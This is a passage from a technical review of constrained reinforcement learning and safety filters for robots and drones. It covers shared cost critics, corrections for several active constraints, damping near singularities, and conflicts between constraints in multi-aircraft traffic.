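|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles out of range | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Joint torques out of range | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Contact other than feet on ground | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
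| Wrong foot timing | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Uncommanded body motion | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Foot slip (m/s) | 0.2 for Raibo, 0.5 for Atlas | 0.15 | 0.35 |

All seven policies met all 11 constraints. The constraints limit averages, so a limit of 0.025 on contact still allows the body to touch something in one step out of 40. The team also ran policies on two real robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, which walked over stairs, slippery slopes and loose planks. Raibo's sensors could directly measure three of the costs during about 25 minutes of outdoor walking. The costs for joint angles, speeds and torques were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, well below the limit of 0.025.

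After each round of simulated walking, the training program judges each action by comparing the costs that followed it with the costs the critic predicted for that state. The difference, called the action's cost advantage, shows whether the action was worse than the policy's usual behaviour.

For each constraint, the program adds log(dₖ − Jₖ)/t to the objective, where Jₖ is the policy's expected cost, dₖ is the limit and t sets how steep the penalty is. This term drops sharply as the cost approaches the limit and is undefined above it, where an untrained policy's cost often starts. The program therefore uses a temporary limit of max(dₖ, Jₖ + αdₖ), with α = 0.02. For example, if the limit on body contact is 0.025 and an untrained robot's body touches the ground in half of all steps, the temporary limit is 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.025 = 0.5005. The temporary limit falls to 0.025 as the policy improves.

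### One critic or ten

Kim and colleagues compared one critic shared across ten constraints with ten separate critics, each the same size as the shared one, and with ten smaller critics that together had as many parameters as the shared one. The program can calculate the left-right constraint without a critic, by comparing the policy's own actions in mirrored states, which probably explains why the comparison covered ten constraints and not 11.

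| Critic | Parameters in total | Prediction loss | Time per training round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.1 million | 0.468 ± 0.120 | 0.23 s |
| Separate, full size | 1 million | 0.435 ± 0.139 | 0.56 s |
| Separate, small | 0.1 million | 0.534 ± 0.205 | 0.33 s |

The shared critic had a 12% lower loss than separate critics with the same total number of parameters, and an 8% higher loss than the full-size critics, which had ten times as many parameters. The policies trained with the shared and full-size critics earned similar rewards. Kim and colleagues concluded that sharing the hidden layers was acceptable and that the network was large enough for all ten outputs.

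Replacing the full-size critics with the shared one also shortened each training round by about 12%. The saving is smaller than it looks in the table because the rest of the round, mainly simulation, took about 2.25 seconds. It should grow with more constraints. If the last hidden layer had 128 neurons, another constraint would add 129 parameters to the shared critic, while another full-size critic would add about 100,000.

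The spreads are roughly two to four times as large as the differences in loss, so the ranking is plausible but not firmly established. Even if the shared critic does have a lower loss, features that several outputs use may not be the reason. Dividing 0.1 million parameters equally gives each small critic about 10,000, whether its constraint is easy or hard to predict, while a shared critic can use most of its capacity for the hard ones.

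Kim and colleagues reported only one loss for all ten outputs, which is a larger gap in the evidence. If the loss for one constraint rose tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, the average over ten outputs would rise by only 0.009, far less than the spread of 0.120. The costs also differ greatly in size. For Raibo, the average cost was 0.001 for torques and 0.32 for uncommanded body motion. The team normalised the advantages before updating the policy, but this happens after the critic makes its predictions and does not balance the critic's loss. A shared critic could therefore have predicted the torque cost badly without visibly changing the combined loss. Reporting each output's error, divided by that signal's own variation, would have shown whether this happened.

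The similar rewards and the satisfied constraints are only indirect evidence that each output is accurate. Some constraints had little effect on training because even the initial policy met them easily, and the logarithmic penalty is almost flat far from the limit. A poor prediction for such a constraint would do little damage. The program also calculates the advantages partly from observed costs, which limits the effect of errors in the critic. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used observed costs alone, without a critic, for the energy use of a humanoid robot and reported comparable performance.

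The main limitation of these critics for a safety filter is that they do not predict sensitivities. They receive the state but not a proposed action, and their correct outputs depend on the policy as well as the robot. Luo and colleagues found that accurate predictions do not guarantee correct sensitivities, so a low loss for a shared critic is weak evidence that a shared sensitivity network would work.

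### Later tests with fewer constraints

Eleven constraints is still a high number compared with later work on legged robots. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Reward Shaping for Acrobatic Robots*, used five costs and five rewards to train a robot to do a backflip. They normalised each reward before training the critics and divided the advantages by their standard deviations, so that no signal would dominate because of its size. *LOCU* (2026) reports tests on a two-legged and a four-legged robot with three constraints, and then with six, including contact with hazards and energy use. Every method in its walking tests used the same type of cost critic, so the results do not show which critic design is best.

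Munn and colleagues trained a critic with more outputs, but for rewards instead of constraints. It has one head for each term in the reward, and several of their tasks have ten or more terms. Compared with a critic that predicts only the total, it improved the final reward by an average of 2.1% over 13 standard tasks and helped in seven of them. On two groups of tasks with extra goals, it reduced the reward by 12%. Their full method did much better on those tasks, but it also adjusts the policy's gradients, so the improvement does not come from the critic alone.

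Evidence for separate critics is also hard to interpret. In *Critic Architecture Matters* (Yardımcı, 2026), a humanoid with separate critics for walking and reaching completed 65.2% of its reaches, and one with a single critic for the combined value completed 53.8%. But each figure comes from one training run, and the runs also differed in the policy update, reward weights and training schedule. Yardımcı concludes that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the critic.

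Huang and colleagues came closest to a second test of the shared cost critic. They trained BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 centimetres tall, to walk with limits on its energy use and on differences between left and right. This worked in simulation and on the real robot. In simulation, they then added constraints on self-collision, foot speed during contact and foot clearance, and trained one critic with a head for each.

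The simulated robot stayed up for much less time with all five constraints than with two. None of the three training algorithms tested brought the self-collision cost down to its limit. Removing that constraint somewhat improved control of energy use, and also removing the one on foot speed made the episodes longer, but the robot still did worse than with the original two. These results are averages of ten runs. It was probably possible to meet all five limits together, because Huang and colleagues had set the three new ones to values that the two-constraint policy had already reached.

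They suspected that differences in scale had slowed the critic's training. The three new limits had sizes of 528, 3.6 and, for self-collision, 0.048. If the costs vary in proportion to their limits, a given percentage error in the largest cost adds about 120 million times as much to the squared loss as the same percentage error in the self-collision cost. This gap is far larger than in the example with signals of 10 and 0.1.

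The critic may also have lacked the right inputs. To predict a self-collision from joint angles, it has to work out where every part of the body is. In the 2023 experiments, Kim and colleagues included a direct reading of body contact in the simulated robots' training state, which probably made the contact cost easier to predict. This may be one reason Atlas, also a humanoid, met its contact constraint.

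A humanoid also has a smaller area of support than a four-legged robot, so more constraints may make the policy harder to train even with a perfect critic. Huang and colleagues did not compare the shared critic with separate ones, so their results do not show how much of the failure came from sharing. For future work, they suggest normalising the costs, giving the critic the positions of the robot's parts in space, or training a separate critic for self-collision.

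## A quadrotor with five limits: correcting for several active constraints

The 2018 formula corrects for only one constraint, so it is not enough when several are active together. Once a filter has identified the active constraints, the exact correction takes only a small matrix calculation. When there are few constraints, a program can find the active ones by trying every combination. Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026) did this in *CALOS* for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that had five constraints on three torques.

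### A correction that breaks another limit

Suppose a policy proposes the action (0.5, 0.4) and the constraints are

a₁ ≤ 0.1 and −0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ ≤ 0.1.

| Action | First signal (limit 0.1) | Second signal (limit 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed: (0.5, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Corrected for the first constraint: (0.1, 0.4) | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Corrected for both: (0.1, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The proposal violates only the first constraint. Lowering a₁ to 0.1 fixes this but raises the second signal above its limit, because that signal's sensitivity to a₁ is negative. The nearest action that satisfies both constraints is (0.1, 0.2), where both are active. The 2018 rule stops at (0.1, 0.4). Using distances instead of multipliers does not help, because the rule still corrects for only one constraint.

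A filter could also correct for the two constraints in turn. From (0.1, 0.4), correcting for the second gives (0.196, 0.272), which breaks the first again. If the filter keeps repeating both corrections, the action converges to (0.1, 0.2), with each round removing 64% of the remaining error. In general, though, the permitted action this procedure reaches may not be the nearest one.

### The formula for a given active set

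Let G be the matrix whose rows are the sensitivities of the active constraints, and let c̄ and C list their current readings and limits. As with a single constraint, the corrected action is a = a₀ − Gᵀλ, now with one multiplier in λ for each active constraint. All of these constraints hold with equality, so c̄ + Ga = C. Substituting the expression for a gives

c̄ + Ga₀ − GGᵀλ = C,

and therefore

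λ = (GGᵀ)⁻¹(Ga₀ + c̄ − C).

The last bracket lists the excesses, which are negative for signals below their limits. The entries of GGᵀ are the dot products of the sensitivity vectors, so they describe how correcting one signal changes another. With one active constraint, the formula reduces to the 2018 formula.

In the example the readings are zero, the excesses are 0.4 and −0.08, and

GGᵀ = [[1, −0.6], [−0.6, 1]].

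Its inverse is [[1, 0.6], [0.6, 1]] divided by 0.64. The multipliers are (0.4 − 0.048)/0.64 = 0.55 and (0.24 − 0.08)/0.64 = 0.25. The corrected action is (0.5 − 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.25, 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.25) = (0.1, 0.2).

The harder part is finding the active set. A natural guess is the set of constraints that the proposed action violates. Goel (2026), in *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections*, proves that the correction for this set is exact if and only if the corrected action satisfies every constraint and no multiplier is negative. In the example above, the guess fails because the corrected action violates the second constraint.

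A negative multiplier indicates a different error, which is treating an inactive constraint as active. Suppose the sensitivities are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and the excesses are 1 and 0.5. Bringing both signals to their limits requires a change of (−1, 0.5), with a multiplier of about −0.83 for the second constraint. A change of (−1, 0) is smaller and leaves the second signal 0.3 below its limit. The second constraint is therefore inactive, even though the proposal violates it.

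Goel's filter tries the set of violated constraints first and searches all the other sets only if that one fails the test. In a simulation with two obstacles and a two-component action, that first set failed for a while because it gave a negative multiplier. Including the resulting searches, the filter took 17 microseconds per action on average, compared with 658 for a standard solver, and the two methods' actions never differed by more than a ten-millionth. The speedup was smaller in the slowest step, where the filter took 3.8 milliseconds and the solver took 20.

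### Nearly parallel constraints

The inverse of GGᵀ becomes very large when two sensitivity vectors lie almost on the same line. Suppose one unit of a₁ raises signal 1 by 1 and lowers signal 2 by 1, while one unit of a₂ raises signal 2 by only 0.02 and does not affect signal 1. At the proposed action, signal 1 is at its limit and signal 2 is 0.01 above its limit. Only a₂ can lower signal 2 without raising signal 1, so a₂ has to fall by 0.01/0.02 = 0.5.

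If a network has learned a sensitivity of 0.01 instead of the true 0.02, the filter lowers a₂ by 1, twice as much as necessary. If it has learned −0.01, the filter raises a₂ by 1 and pushes signal 2 to 0.03 over its limit. The same sensitivity errors, 0.01 and 0.03, would change the correction by only 1% and 3% if the true sensitivity were 1.

If two sensitivity vectors have length 1 and their lines meet at an angle θ, the formula can multiply an error in the excesses by up to 1/√(1 − cos θ). This factor is 1 at 90°, about 8 at 10° and about 81 at 1°.

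If the vectors point in nearly the same direction, the filter has some protection, because a large correction would usually involve a negative multiplier, and the filter drops constraints with negative multipliers. If they point in nearly opposite directions, as in the example, both multipliers can be large and positive. Both cases can occur in power networks. On an unbranched feeder with ten equal segments, the sensitivities of the last two voltages to reactive power are only 2.6° apart. The two constraint vectors point in nearly the same direction if both voltages are too high, and in nearly opposite directions if one is too high and the other too low.

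Even an exact solver cannot remove this problem. Agrawal, Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity*, give an example with the constraints a₁ ≤ 1 and a₁ + xa₂ ≥ 1 + x, where x is the second constraint's sensitivity to a₂. If the proposed action is (−2, 0), the nearest permitted action is close to (1, 0) when x is slightly below zero and (1, 1) when x is slightly above zero. So a network that gets the sign of x wrong near zero changes a₂ by about one unit.

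### Damping the inverse

The usual remedy is to add a small positive number ρ to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it:

λ = (GGᵀ + ρI)⁻¹(Ga₀ + c̄ − C),

where I is the identity matrix. Engineers have long used this for robot arms near a singular configuration, a pose in which a small movement of the hand would require very fast joints. As *Analytically Informed Inverse Kinematics Solution at Singularities* (2024) sets out, the damped formula minimises the squared error in the hand's movement plus a multiple of the squared joint speeds. In a safety filter, it trades the remaining excess against the size of the change in the action.

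With ρ = 0.01, the damped correction in the example changes each component by less than 0.01. It leaves both signals about 0.005 over their limits, whether the network has learned 0.02 or −0.01. Damping prevents the large wrong action, but both signals still slightly exceed their limits even when the model is right. Repeating the correction helps little here, because each pass removes only about 2% of the remaining excess.

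Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee (2026), in *Singularity Avoidance in Inverse Kinematics*, point out that constant damping also reduces accuracy where the inverse is harmless. They describe methods that increase the damping only as the determinant approaches zero, and others that damp only the weak directions. A neural network can also set the damping, but its output must have a positive lower bound, or the damping may vanish where it matters most.

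Agrawal and colleagues propose a correction that changes smoothly and still satisfies every constraint. The designer supplies an action that is always safe. The filter finds the largest ball around that action that lies within all the limits, then moves the proposal to the nearest point of the ball. In the first example, the ball around (0, 0) has a radius of 0.1, and the result is about (0.078, 0.062). This changes the proposal by 0.54, compared with 0.45 for the exact correction. The method excludes some permitted actions, and its guarantee still assumes correct sensitivities.

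### CALOS: five constraints on three torques

Cesareo and colleagues simulated a quadrotor in which a policy sets the total thrust and three torques, and the safety layer corrects only the torques. Four constraints keep roll and pitch between −60° and 60°. The fifth is a Lyapunov condition, which requires an energy-like quantity V to fall at a rate of at least cV, where c is a positive constant. V grows with the tilt error and the speed of rotation, so the condition damps the quadrotor's swings.

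All five constraints are linear in the torques, with sensitivities that follow from the drone's orientation, rotation and inertia. The exact version, CALOS-QP, finds the active set by enumeration. Because there are three torques, at most three independent constraints can be active at once, so the possible active sets are the empty set, 5 single constraints, 10 pairs and 10 triples, or 26 in total. For each set, the layer solves the formula above and discards the result if a multiplier is negative or the torque breaks any constraint. It applies the remaining candidate with the smallest change. Eight of the 26 sets contain both the upper and the lower limit on the same tilt, which cannot be active together, so checking 18 would be enough.

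If no candidate passes, the layer applies the policy's own torque, clipped to what the actuators can deliver. This protects the hardware but does not enforce the tilt limits. Other filters relax the less important constraints instead.

The approximate version, CALOS-P, applies a damped correction to all five constraints together. The damping is needed because five sensitivity vectors in three dimensions are never independent, so the plain inverse does not exist. Cesareo and colleagues intended CALOS-P to be faster in large batches, but it does not guarantee the smallest change. They trained on 4,096 simulated drones in parallel for about a billion steps, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method.

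They also tested a cascade that handles the constraints one after another. It corrects the tilt, scales down all the torques to satisfy the Lyapunov condition, and checks the tilt again. When the drone is far from the target, V is large, so the scaling removes nearly all the torque when the drone needs it to recover.

The table gives the drone's average sideways distance from each of three paths. The policies trained only on the first path. The last two columns come from tests on that path in which the drone started far from where it should have been.

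| Method | Training path (m) | Larger, faster path (m) | Circle (m) | Largest roll | Longest violation (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 0.157 | 0.171 | 0.165 | 116.9° | 6 |
| Tilt limits only | 0.081 | 0.107 | 0.040 | 68.7° | 3 |
| Lyapunov condition only | 0.127 | 0.256 | 0.569 | 180.0° | 27 |
| Cascade | 0.108 | 0.243 | 0.352 | 175.4° | 14 |
| CALOS-P | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.043 | 71.5° | 3 |
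| CALOS-QP | 0.069 | 0.113 | 0.042 | 99.9° | 9 |

Handling the constraints together worked much better than the cascade. On the training path, both versions of CALOS reduced the tracking error by more than half compared with no layer. Much of this improvement was in the policies. With the layer switched off after training, the errors on that path were 0.062 and 0.067 metres, almost the same as with it on. Cesareo and colleagues report only tracking results for that test, so we can't tell from it whether the policies would respect the tilt limits without the layer.

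CALOS-QP never broke the roll limit from a normal start on the training path, but it let the roll reach almost 100° from the distant start. There, the layer with tilt limits alone was safer than either version of CALOS, with roll violations in 1,122 episodes, compared with 3,069 for CALOS-QP and 4,096 for CALOS-P. Cesareo and colleagues describe a test of 200 episodes, but these counts seem to refer to the 4,096 parallel simulations.

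CALOS-QP nevertheless found a solution at every step, so it never needed its fallback. This is probably because the quadratic program has no bounds on the torques, so a solution can require more torque than the actuators can deliver. The program's feasibility is therefore weak evidence that the drone could meet its limits. The results also don't show that the approximate solver is better than the exact one, because each method had its own trained policy.

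### When there are too many sets to try

With K constraints and m action components, the number of candidate sets is the sum of the binomial coefficients "K choose k" for k from 0 to the smaller of m and K. The table lists this number for several cases.

| Case | Constraints | Action components | Candidate sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALOS | 5 | 3 | 26 |
| Three torques, more limits | 30 | 3 | 4,526 |
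| The cooling plants of Luo and colleagues, measurement limits only | 24 | 12 | 9.7 million |
| The robot arm of Pham and colleagues | 56 | 6 | 36.7 million |

A computer can test the sets in parallel, but 4,526 sets for each of 4,096 simulated drones would require 18.5 million small calculations per step. An iterative solver instead improves one estimate of the action and its multipliers until the constraints hold and the multipliers satisfy the optimality conditions. Pham and colleagues used 36 constraints on the arm's joints and 20 to prevent collisions. Their solver typically converged in about five iterations, and the layer added about 4 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 60.

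Newer solvers handle many quadratic programs at once. *CuPIQP* (Song, Schwan and colleagues, 2026) presents one that runs on a graphics processor and was tested on batches of up to 16,384. In its version for dense matrices, the linear system at each iteration has one row per action component, and the work of building it grows in proportion to the number of constraints. The solver also adds small numbers to the diagonal so that it can still solve problems with dependent constraints. Unlike fixed damping, these numbers shrink as the solution improves, and the solver stops only when the original constraints hold to within a tolerance. It was up to 18.8 times as fast as Moreau, another batch solver.

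Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, timed enumeration and a widely used iterative solver on 500 random programs of each size. Enumeration was faster with few constraints and slower with many.

They also found a way to avoid most of the searches. The active set usually stays the same from one control step to the next, so their filter first tests the previous set and searches again only if the test fails. A simulation of three quadrotors among 16 obstacles had 72 constraints on nine control inputs, which would give more than 85 billion candidate sets. The filter called an iterative solver at only 112 of 2,000 steps, and on average it computed actions 6.7 times as fast as solving the program at every step. The shortcut also sped up reinforcement learning with 4,096 parallel environments, and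 the speedup grew with the number of obstacles.

### Two constraints on a Stewart platform

With two constraints there are only four active sets, so a designer can write out a formula for each. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) does this for a robot with a two-component velocity command. If the command violates one constraint, the filter corrects for it and checks the other. If the corrected command violates the other constraint, the filter solves for both. This gives the right answer in the example at the start of this section.

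*Design and Experimental Validation of Closed-Form CBF-Based Safe Control for Stewart Platform* (Cinun, Tamba and colleagues, 2025) tests a two-constraint formula on hardware. A Stewart platform is a plate on six motor-driven legs, the mechanism under many flight simulators. One constraint limits the platform's position and the other limits its velocity. When both are active, the formula works only if the platform is moving and the two sensitivity vectors are not parallel.

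Their controller chooses the case based only on which constraints the proposed forces violate. If they violate just one, it corrects for that one without checking whether the corrected forces violate the other. In the example, it would stop at (0.1, 0.4), which violates the second constraint. If the proposed forces violate both, it makes both active without checking the signs of the multipliers, so it may change the forces more than necessary.

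When there are more than two constraints, Cinun and colleagues merge all the position limits into one smooth minimum and all the velocity limits into another. Merging the position limits loses no information about sensitivities, because their barriers all respond to the forces in the same way and only the strictest one matters. But the velocity limits on different axes have different sensitivities, so merging them can exclude permitted forces.

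In a 60-second trial on the real platform, the controller without a filter broke the velocity limits. Both the closed form and a standard solver kept the platform within them. While constraints were active, the closed form took 0.58 milliseconds per step on average and the solver took 4.98. The longest times were 2.4 and 13.7 milliseconds, respectively. The closed form can therefore work in practice, but the trial's few movements between fixed points may not have produced the case it misses.

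### Which sensitivities came from data

Most of these filters solve for several active constraints with sensitivities that people derived from known equations.

| Work | Sensitivities | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| Dalal and colleagues | learned | learned policy |
| Pham and colleagues | known equations | learned policy |
| Cesareo and colleagues | known equations | learned policy |
| Mestres and colleagues | known equations | hand-designed controller; learned policy in one test |
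| Goel | known equations | hand-designed controller |
| Cinun and colleagues | known equations | hand-designed controller |

The 2018 formula never inverts a matrix, so nearly parallel constraints cannot amplify its errors. The collision filter of Sheebaelhamd and colleagues and the voltage filter of Shi and colleagues lack this protection because they combine learned sensitivities with a full solver.

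A low prediction error is little evidence that the corrections are right, as with the cooling plants of Luo and colleagues. In the example with the sensitivity of 0.02, a network that has learned −0.01 mispredicts signal 2 by at most 0.03 for any a₂ between −1 and 1, yet this error reverses the correction. A designer would therefore need to check the angles between the learned sensitivity vectors, as well as the accuracy of each output, before relying on a joint model.

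## Drones in close traffic: constraints that can be met singly but not together

Even with exact sensitivities and an exact solver, a filter can reach a state in which no action satisfies every constraint. This may become unavoidable seconds earlier, while the quadratic program still has a solution. The danger is greatest in close air traffic, because an aircraft that turns away from one neighbour may turn towards another.

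### A wall ahead and a vehicle behind

A vehicle travels at 10 m/s towards a wall 20 m ahead. Stopping from speed v within a distance d requires a deceleration of v²/(2d), so the vehicle has to brake at 100/40 = 2.5 m/s² or more. A second vehicle follows at the same speed and the minimum allowed gap. It can brake at no more than 2 m/s², so it needs 100/4 = 25 m to stop.

The lead vehicle can satisfy either constraint alone. If it can brake at 5 m/s², it can stop within 10 m, well before the wall. It can also keep the gap by never braking harder than 2 m/s². But no braking schedule satisfies both constraints. The follower travels at least 25 m, even if it brakes fully right away. The gap is already at its minimum, so the lead vehicle must also travel at least 25 m to keep it, but the wall is only 20 m away.

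Let s be the distance by which the gap exceeds its minimum. At 10 m/s, the wall constraint alone requires d ≥ 10 and the gap constraint alone requires s ≥ 0. Satisfying both also requires d + s ≥ 25.

| Distance to wall | Spare gap | Wall constraint alone | Gap constraint alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0 m | possible | possible | impossible |
| 20 m | 5 m | possible | possible | just possible |
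| 12 m | 10 m | possible | possible | impossible |
| 30 m | 0 m | possible | possible | possible |

On a graph of d against s, the two separate requirements leave a region with a corner at d = 10 and s = 0. The joint requirement cuts a triangle off that corner. A region like this triangle, where states are safe for each constraint separately but not for all of them together, is called a leaky corner, or leaking corner. A system that enters a leaky corner will inevitably violate at least one constraint (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025, *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*).

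A filter may detect the conflict late. Suppose it enforces the wall constraint only when the vehicle needs its full 5 m/s² of braking to stop in time. The gap constraint allows at most 2 m/s². Even if the policy brakes at that rate from the start, after 2.1 seconds the vehicle is still moving at 5.8 m/s, with 3.3 m left before the wall. The wall constraint now requires 5 m/s², so the program has no solution. It had one at every earlier step, although a violation was unavoidable from the start.

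### The value of a state

Reachability analysis finds the states from which a system can stay safe. It assigns each state a value, which is the smallest margin that will occur in the future if the controller acts as well as possible. Write Mᵢ(a) for the smallest margin of constraint i along the path that follows from a sequence of actions a. The value for constraint i alone is

Vᵢ = maxₐ Mᵢ(a),

and a state is safe for that constraint if Vᵢ is zero or more. The value for all the constraints together is

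V = maxₐ minᵢ Mᵢ(a).

Taking the minimum of the separate values gives minᵢ maxₐ Mᵢ(a) instead. This is never smaller than V and can be larger, because each maximum may use a different action sequence. In the braking example, the separate values are 10 m for the wall and 0 m for the gap, so their minimum is 0 m and the state seems barely safe. The best single schedule stops the lead vehicle after 22.5 m, which misses each limit by 2.5 m, so V is −2.5 m. A merged signal computed from the separate values would have the same error.

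Calculating V directly usually takes too much computation. The standard method solves an equation on a grid of states, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (Chen, Herbert and Tomlin, 2016) puts the practical limit at about five variables. Two air taxis in level flight require five: two for their relative position, one for their relative heading and one for each speed. Choi and colleagues computed the value function for such a pair in under an hour on one graphics processor. A third aircraft adds four variables, which would make the grid 6.25 million times as large with 50 grid points per variable.

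In *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016) split a system into subsystems that may share an action and analysed each one separately. The results combine exactly if the system is unsafe only when both subsystems are unsafe at the same moment. For example, a car is inside a rectangular obstacle only if its position overlaps the rectangle both lengthwise and sideways. Analysing the two directions separately took about 30 seconds on a fine grid, compared with about 80 minutes for the whole problem.

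A controller with several limits is unsafe if it breaks any one of them. The separate results for each subsystem combine exactly if each subsystem has its own action, but not always if they share one, because the action that keeps one subsystem safe may not keep the other safe. *Threshold Strategy for a Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes leaking corners to inconsistent controls.

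### Air taxis that are safe in pairs

Choi and colleagues studied drones and air taxis that fly to a series of waypoints and must stay at least a distance r from one another. Each aircraft chooses its own actions based on what it can observe nearby. For each pair, the value V is the largest minimum distance the two can keep if they cooperate. The barrier function is B = V − r.

The filter for a pair corrects the two proposed actions together so that dB/dt ≥ −γB, where γ is a positive constant. Both aircraft solve the same optimization problem, and each carries out its part of the solution. Because B comes from the vehicles' equations of motion and the limits on their actions, it reflects that an air taxi turns slowly and cannot stop in mid-air.

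In one simulation, an air taxi flies at 110 knots towards two others, about 1.3 and 1.4 km away. When only the nearer one is present, the filter keeps the pair apart. With all three, every pair again starts in its own safe set, but the aircraft come closer than the required distance even though all three try to avoid it. Choi and colleagues attribute this to a leaky corner. The simulation shows that pairwise filtering fails from this starting point, but proving that no coordinated manoeuvre could have worked would require the larger calculation with three aircraft.

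The method avoids that calculation by estimating where conflicts could begin. It uses a second value, V_worst, which assumes that the other aircraft makes the worst possible moves instead of cooperating. The conflict range is the smallest distance beyond which V_worst is at least r in every relative state. Beyond this range, an aircraft can avoid another whatever the other does. For air taxis with a required distance of 2,200 feet, the conflict range is 4,600 feet. For the small Crazyflie drones in the experiments, the required distance is 0.5 m and the conflict range is 1 m.

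An aircraft has no conflict between its own constraints if it is in the pairwise safe set with every neighbour and at most one neighbour is within the conflict range. It can cooperate with that neighbour, and the others can avoid it by their own steering, whatever the aircraft does. This condition is cautious, because many states with two neighbours in range are also safe. It also covers only the constraints that involve this aircraft, so two neighbours could still come into conflict with each other while avoiding it. Choi and colleagues leave that problem to the learned policy.

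### Training a policy to avoid the conflict

The policy's reward includes a penalty when more than one other aircraft is within the conflict range. The penalty increases the closer each neighbour is and the faster it approaches. A single neighbour incurs no penalty because the filter can handle one pair. The policy therefore learns to avoid crowding without having to avoid every close encounter.

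For the first half of training, the policy flies without a filter or a safety penalty. The training program then switches the filter on and gradually increases the required distance from zero to its full value. A strict filter from the start would restrict exploration and produce an overly cautious policy.

After training, each aircraft calculates B for every neighbour it can observe, and the filter enforces the constraint only for the neighbour with the smallest value. Like the 2018 safety layer, the filter corrects for one constraint at a time, but here all the values are distances in the same unit and already account for how the vehicles can move. The correction can still push an aircraft towards a third one, and the design relies on the trained policy to make this rare.

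Choi and colleagues trained policies with four drones and tested them in simulation with eight, which had to fly between two parallel lines in random order. The table gives the share of drones that reached their goals and the share of recorded moments at which drones were too close. The exponential barrier is designed by hand and does not account for limits on acceleration. DG-PPO learns barriers without a model of the drones.

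| Method | Reached goal | Too close |
|---|---|---|
| DG-PPO | 100% | 9.1% |
| Exponential barrier | 93% | 8.8% |
| Choi and colleagues | 100% | 0% |

With four drones, all three methods had almost no such moments, so success with a few vehicles did not predict success with more. The new method had an unfair advantage in the comparison because it had the equations of motion and DG-PPO did not. The comparison also covers only 25 episodes per method, and the proof does not extend to encounters among several drones.

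In a hardware test, three Crazyflie drones had to pass through two shared waypoints before landing. They finished in 12.95 seconds with the new policy and in 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. In the slower flight, the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint that others were passing, so the drone had to come back for a second attempt.

That difference probably overstates the usual benefit. In 100 simulated episodes of the same layout, drones took an average of 16.9 seconds to travel with the new policy and 19.1 seconds with one trained without any safety information. A policy trained with the filter but without the conflict penalty was slightly faster, at 16.1 seconds. In a harder test with six drones, adding the filter and the gradual schedule to training reduced the share of moments with more than one neighbour in range from 21.9% to 16.9%, and adding the conflict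 penalty reduced it to 15.1%.

Penalizing every intervention by the filter reduced that share much more, to 6.9%, but the drones then reached only 1.7 of their three waypoints on average, compared with 2.4 for the new policy. A policy can avoid conflicts by keeping the drones away from their waypoints.

The air-taxi simulations used estimates of future peak traffic around San Francisco Bay. Eight aircraft merged into one corridor in the first scenario, and 16 flew along two crossing corridors in the second. The required distance between aircraft was 1,500 feet, and each result is an average of 25 episodes. "Conflict" in the table means that an aircraft had more than one neighbour within the conflict range.

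| Scenario | Safety information in training | Travel time | Too close | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | none | 676 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Merging | filter | 618 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merging | filter and conflict penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Crossing | none | 987 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Crossing | filter | 781 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Crossing | filter and conflict penalty | 661 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

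The full method was the fastest in both scenarios, cutting travel time by about a third compared with the policy trained without safety information. The safety results are less clear. In the merging scenario, the full method had a higher conflict rate than that policy, but its flights were shorter, so the time in conflict per flight was about the same (14 seconds for the full method and 16 for the other policy). In the crossing scenario, drones were too close to each other almost equally often under the two policies. No policy prevented this entirely, so the method makes leaky corners less of a problem but does not remove them.

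The simulated aircraft all flew at one altitude, so they could not climb or descend to escape a conflict. In the hardware tests, a motion-capture system supplied the positions that the drones would normally have to sense for themselves. Choi and colleagues did not analyse the effect of a limited communication range.

### When several barrier functions are compatible

For some systems, mathematicians can prove that the filter will always have a solution. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, start from a test for a single state. Write each constraint as cᵢ + dᵢ · a ≥ 0, where dᵢ holds its sensitivities to the action. If the action itself has no bounds, some action satisfies all the constraints exactly when

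Σᵢ λᵢdᵢ = 0 implies Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ ≥ 0

for all weights λᵢ that are zero or more. One direction is easy to see. If an action satisfies every constraint, the weighted sum of the left-hand sides cannot be negative. When the sensitivities cancel, only Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ remains of that sum.

In the braking example with constant braking a, the wall constraint is a − 2.5 ≥ 0 and the follower constraint is 2 − a ≥ 0. Adding them with weights of 1 cancels the sensitivities and leaves a constant of −0.5, which is negative, so no value of a satisfies both.

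Checking constraints in pairs is not always enough. Suppose an aircraft has to accelerate by at least 1 m/s² in each of three directions that are 120° apart. Any two of these constraints can be met together. But the aircraft's accelerations along the three directions always add up to zero, so they can't all be at least 1 m/s².

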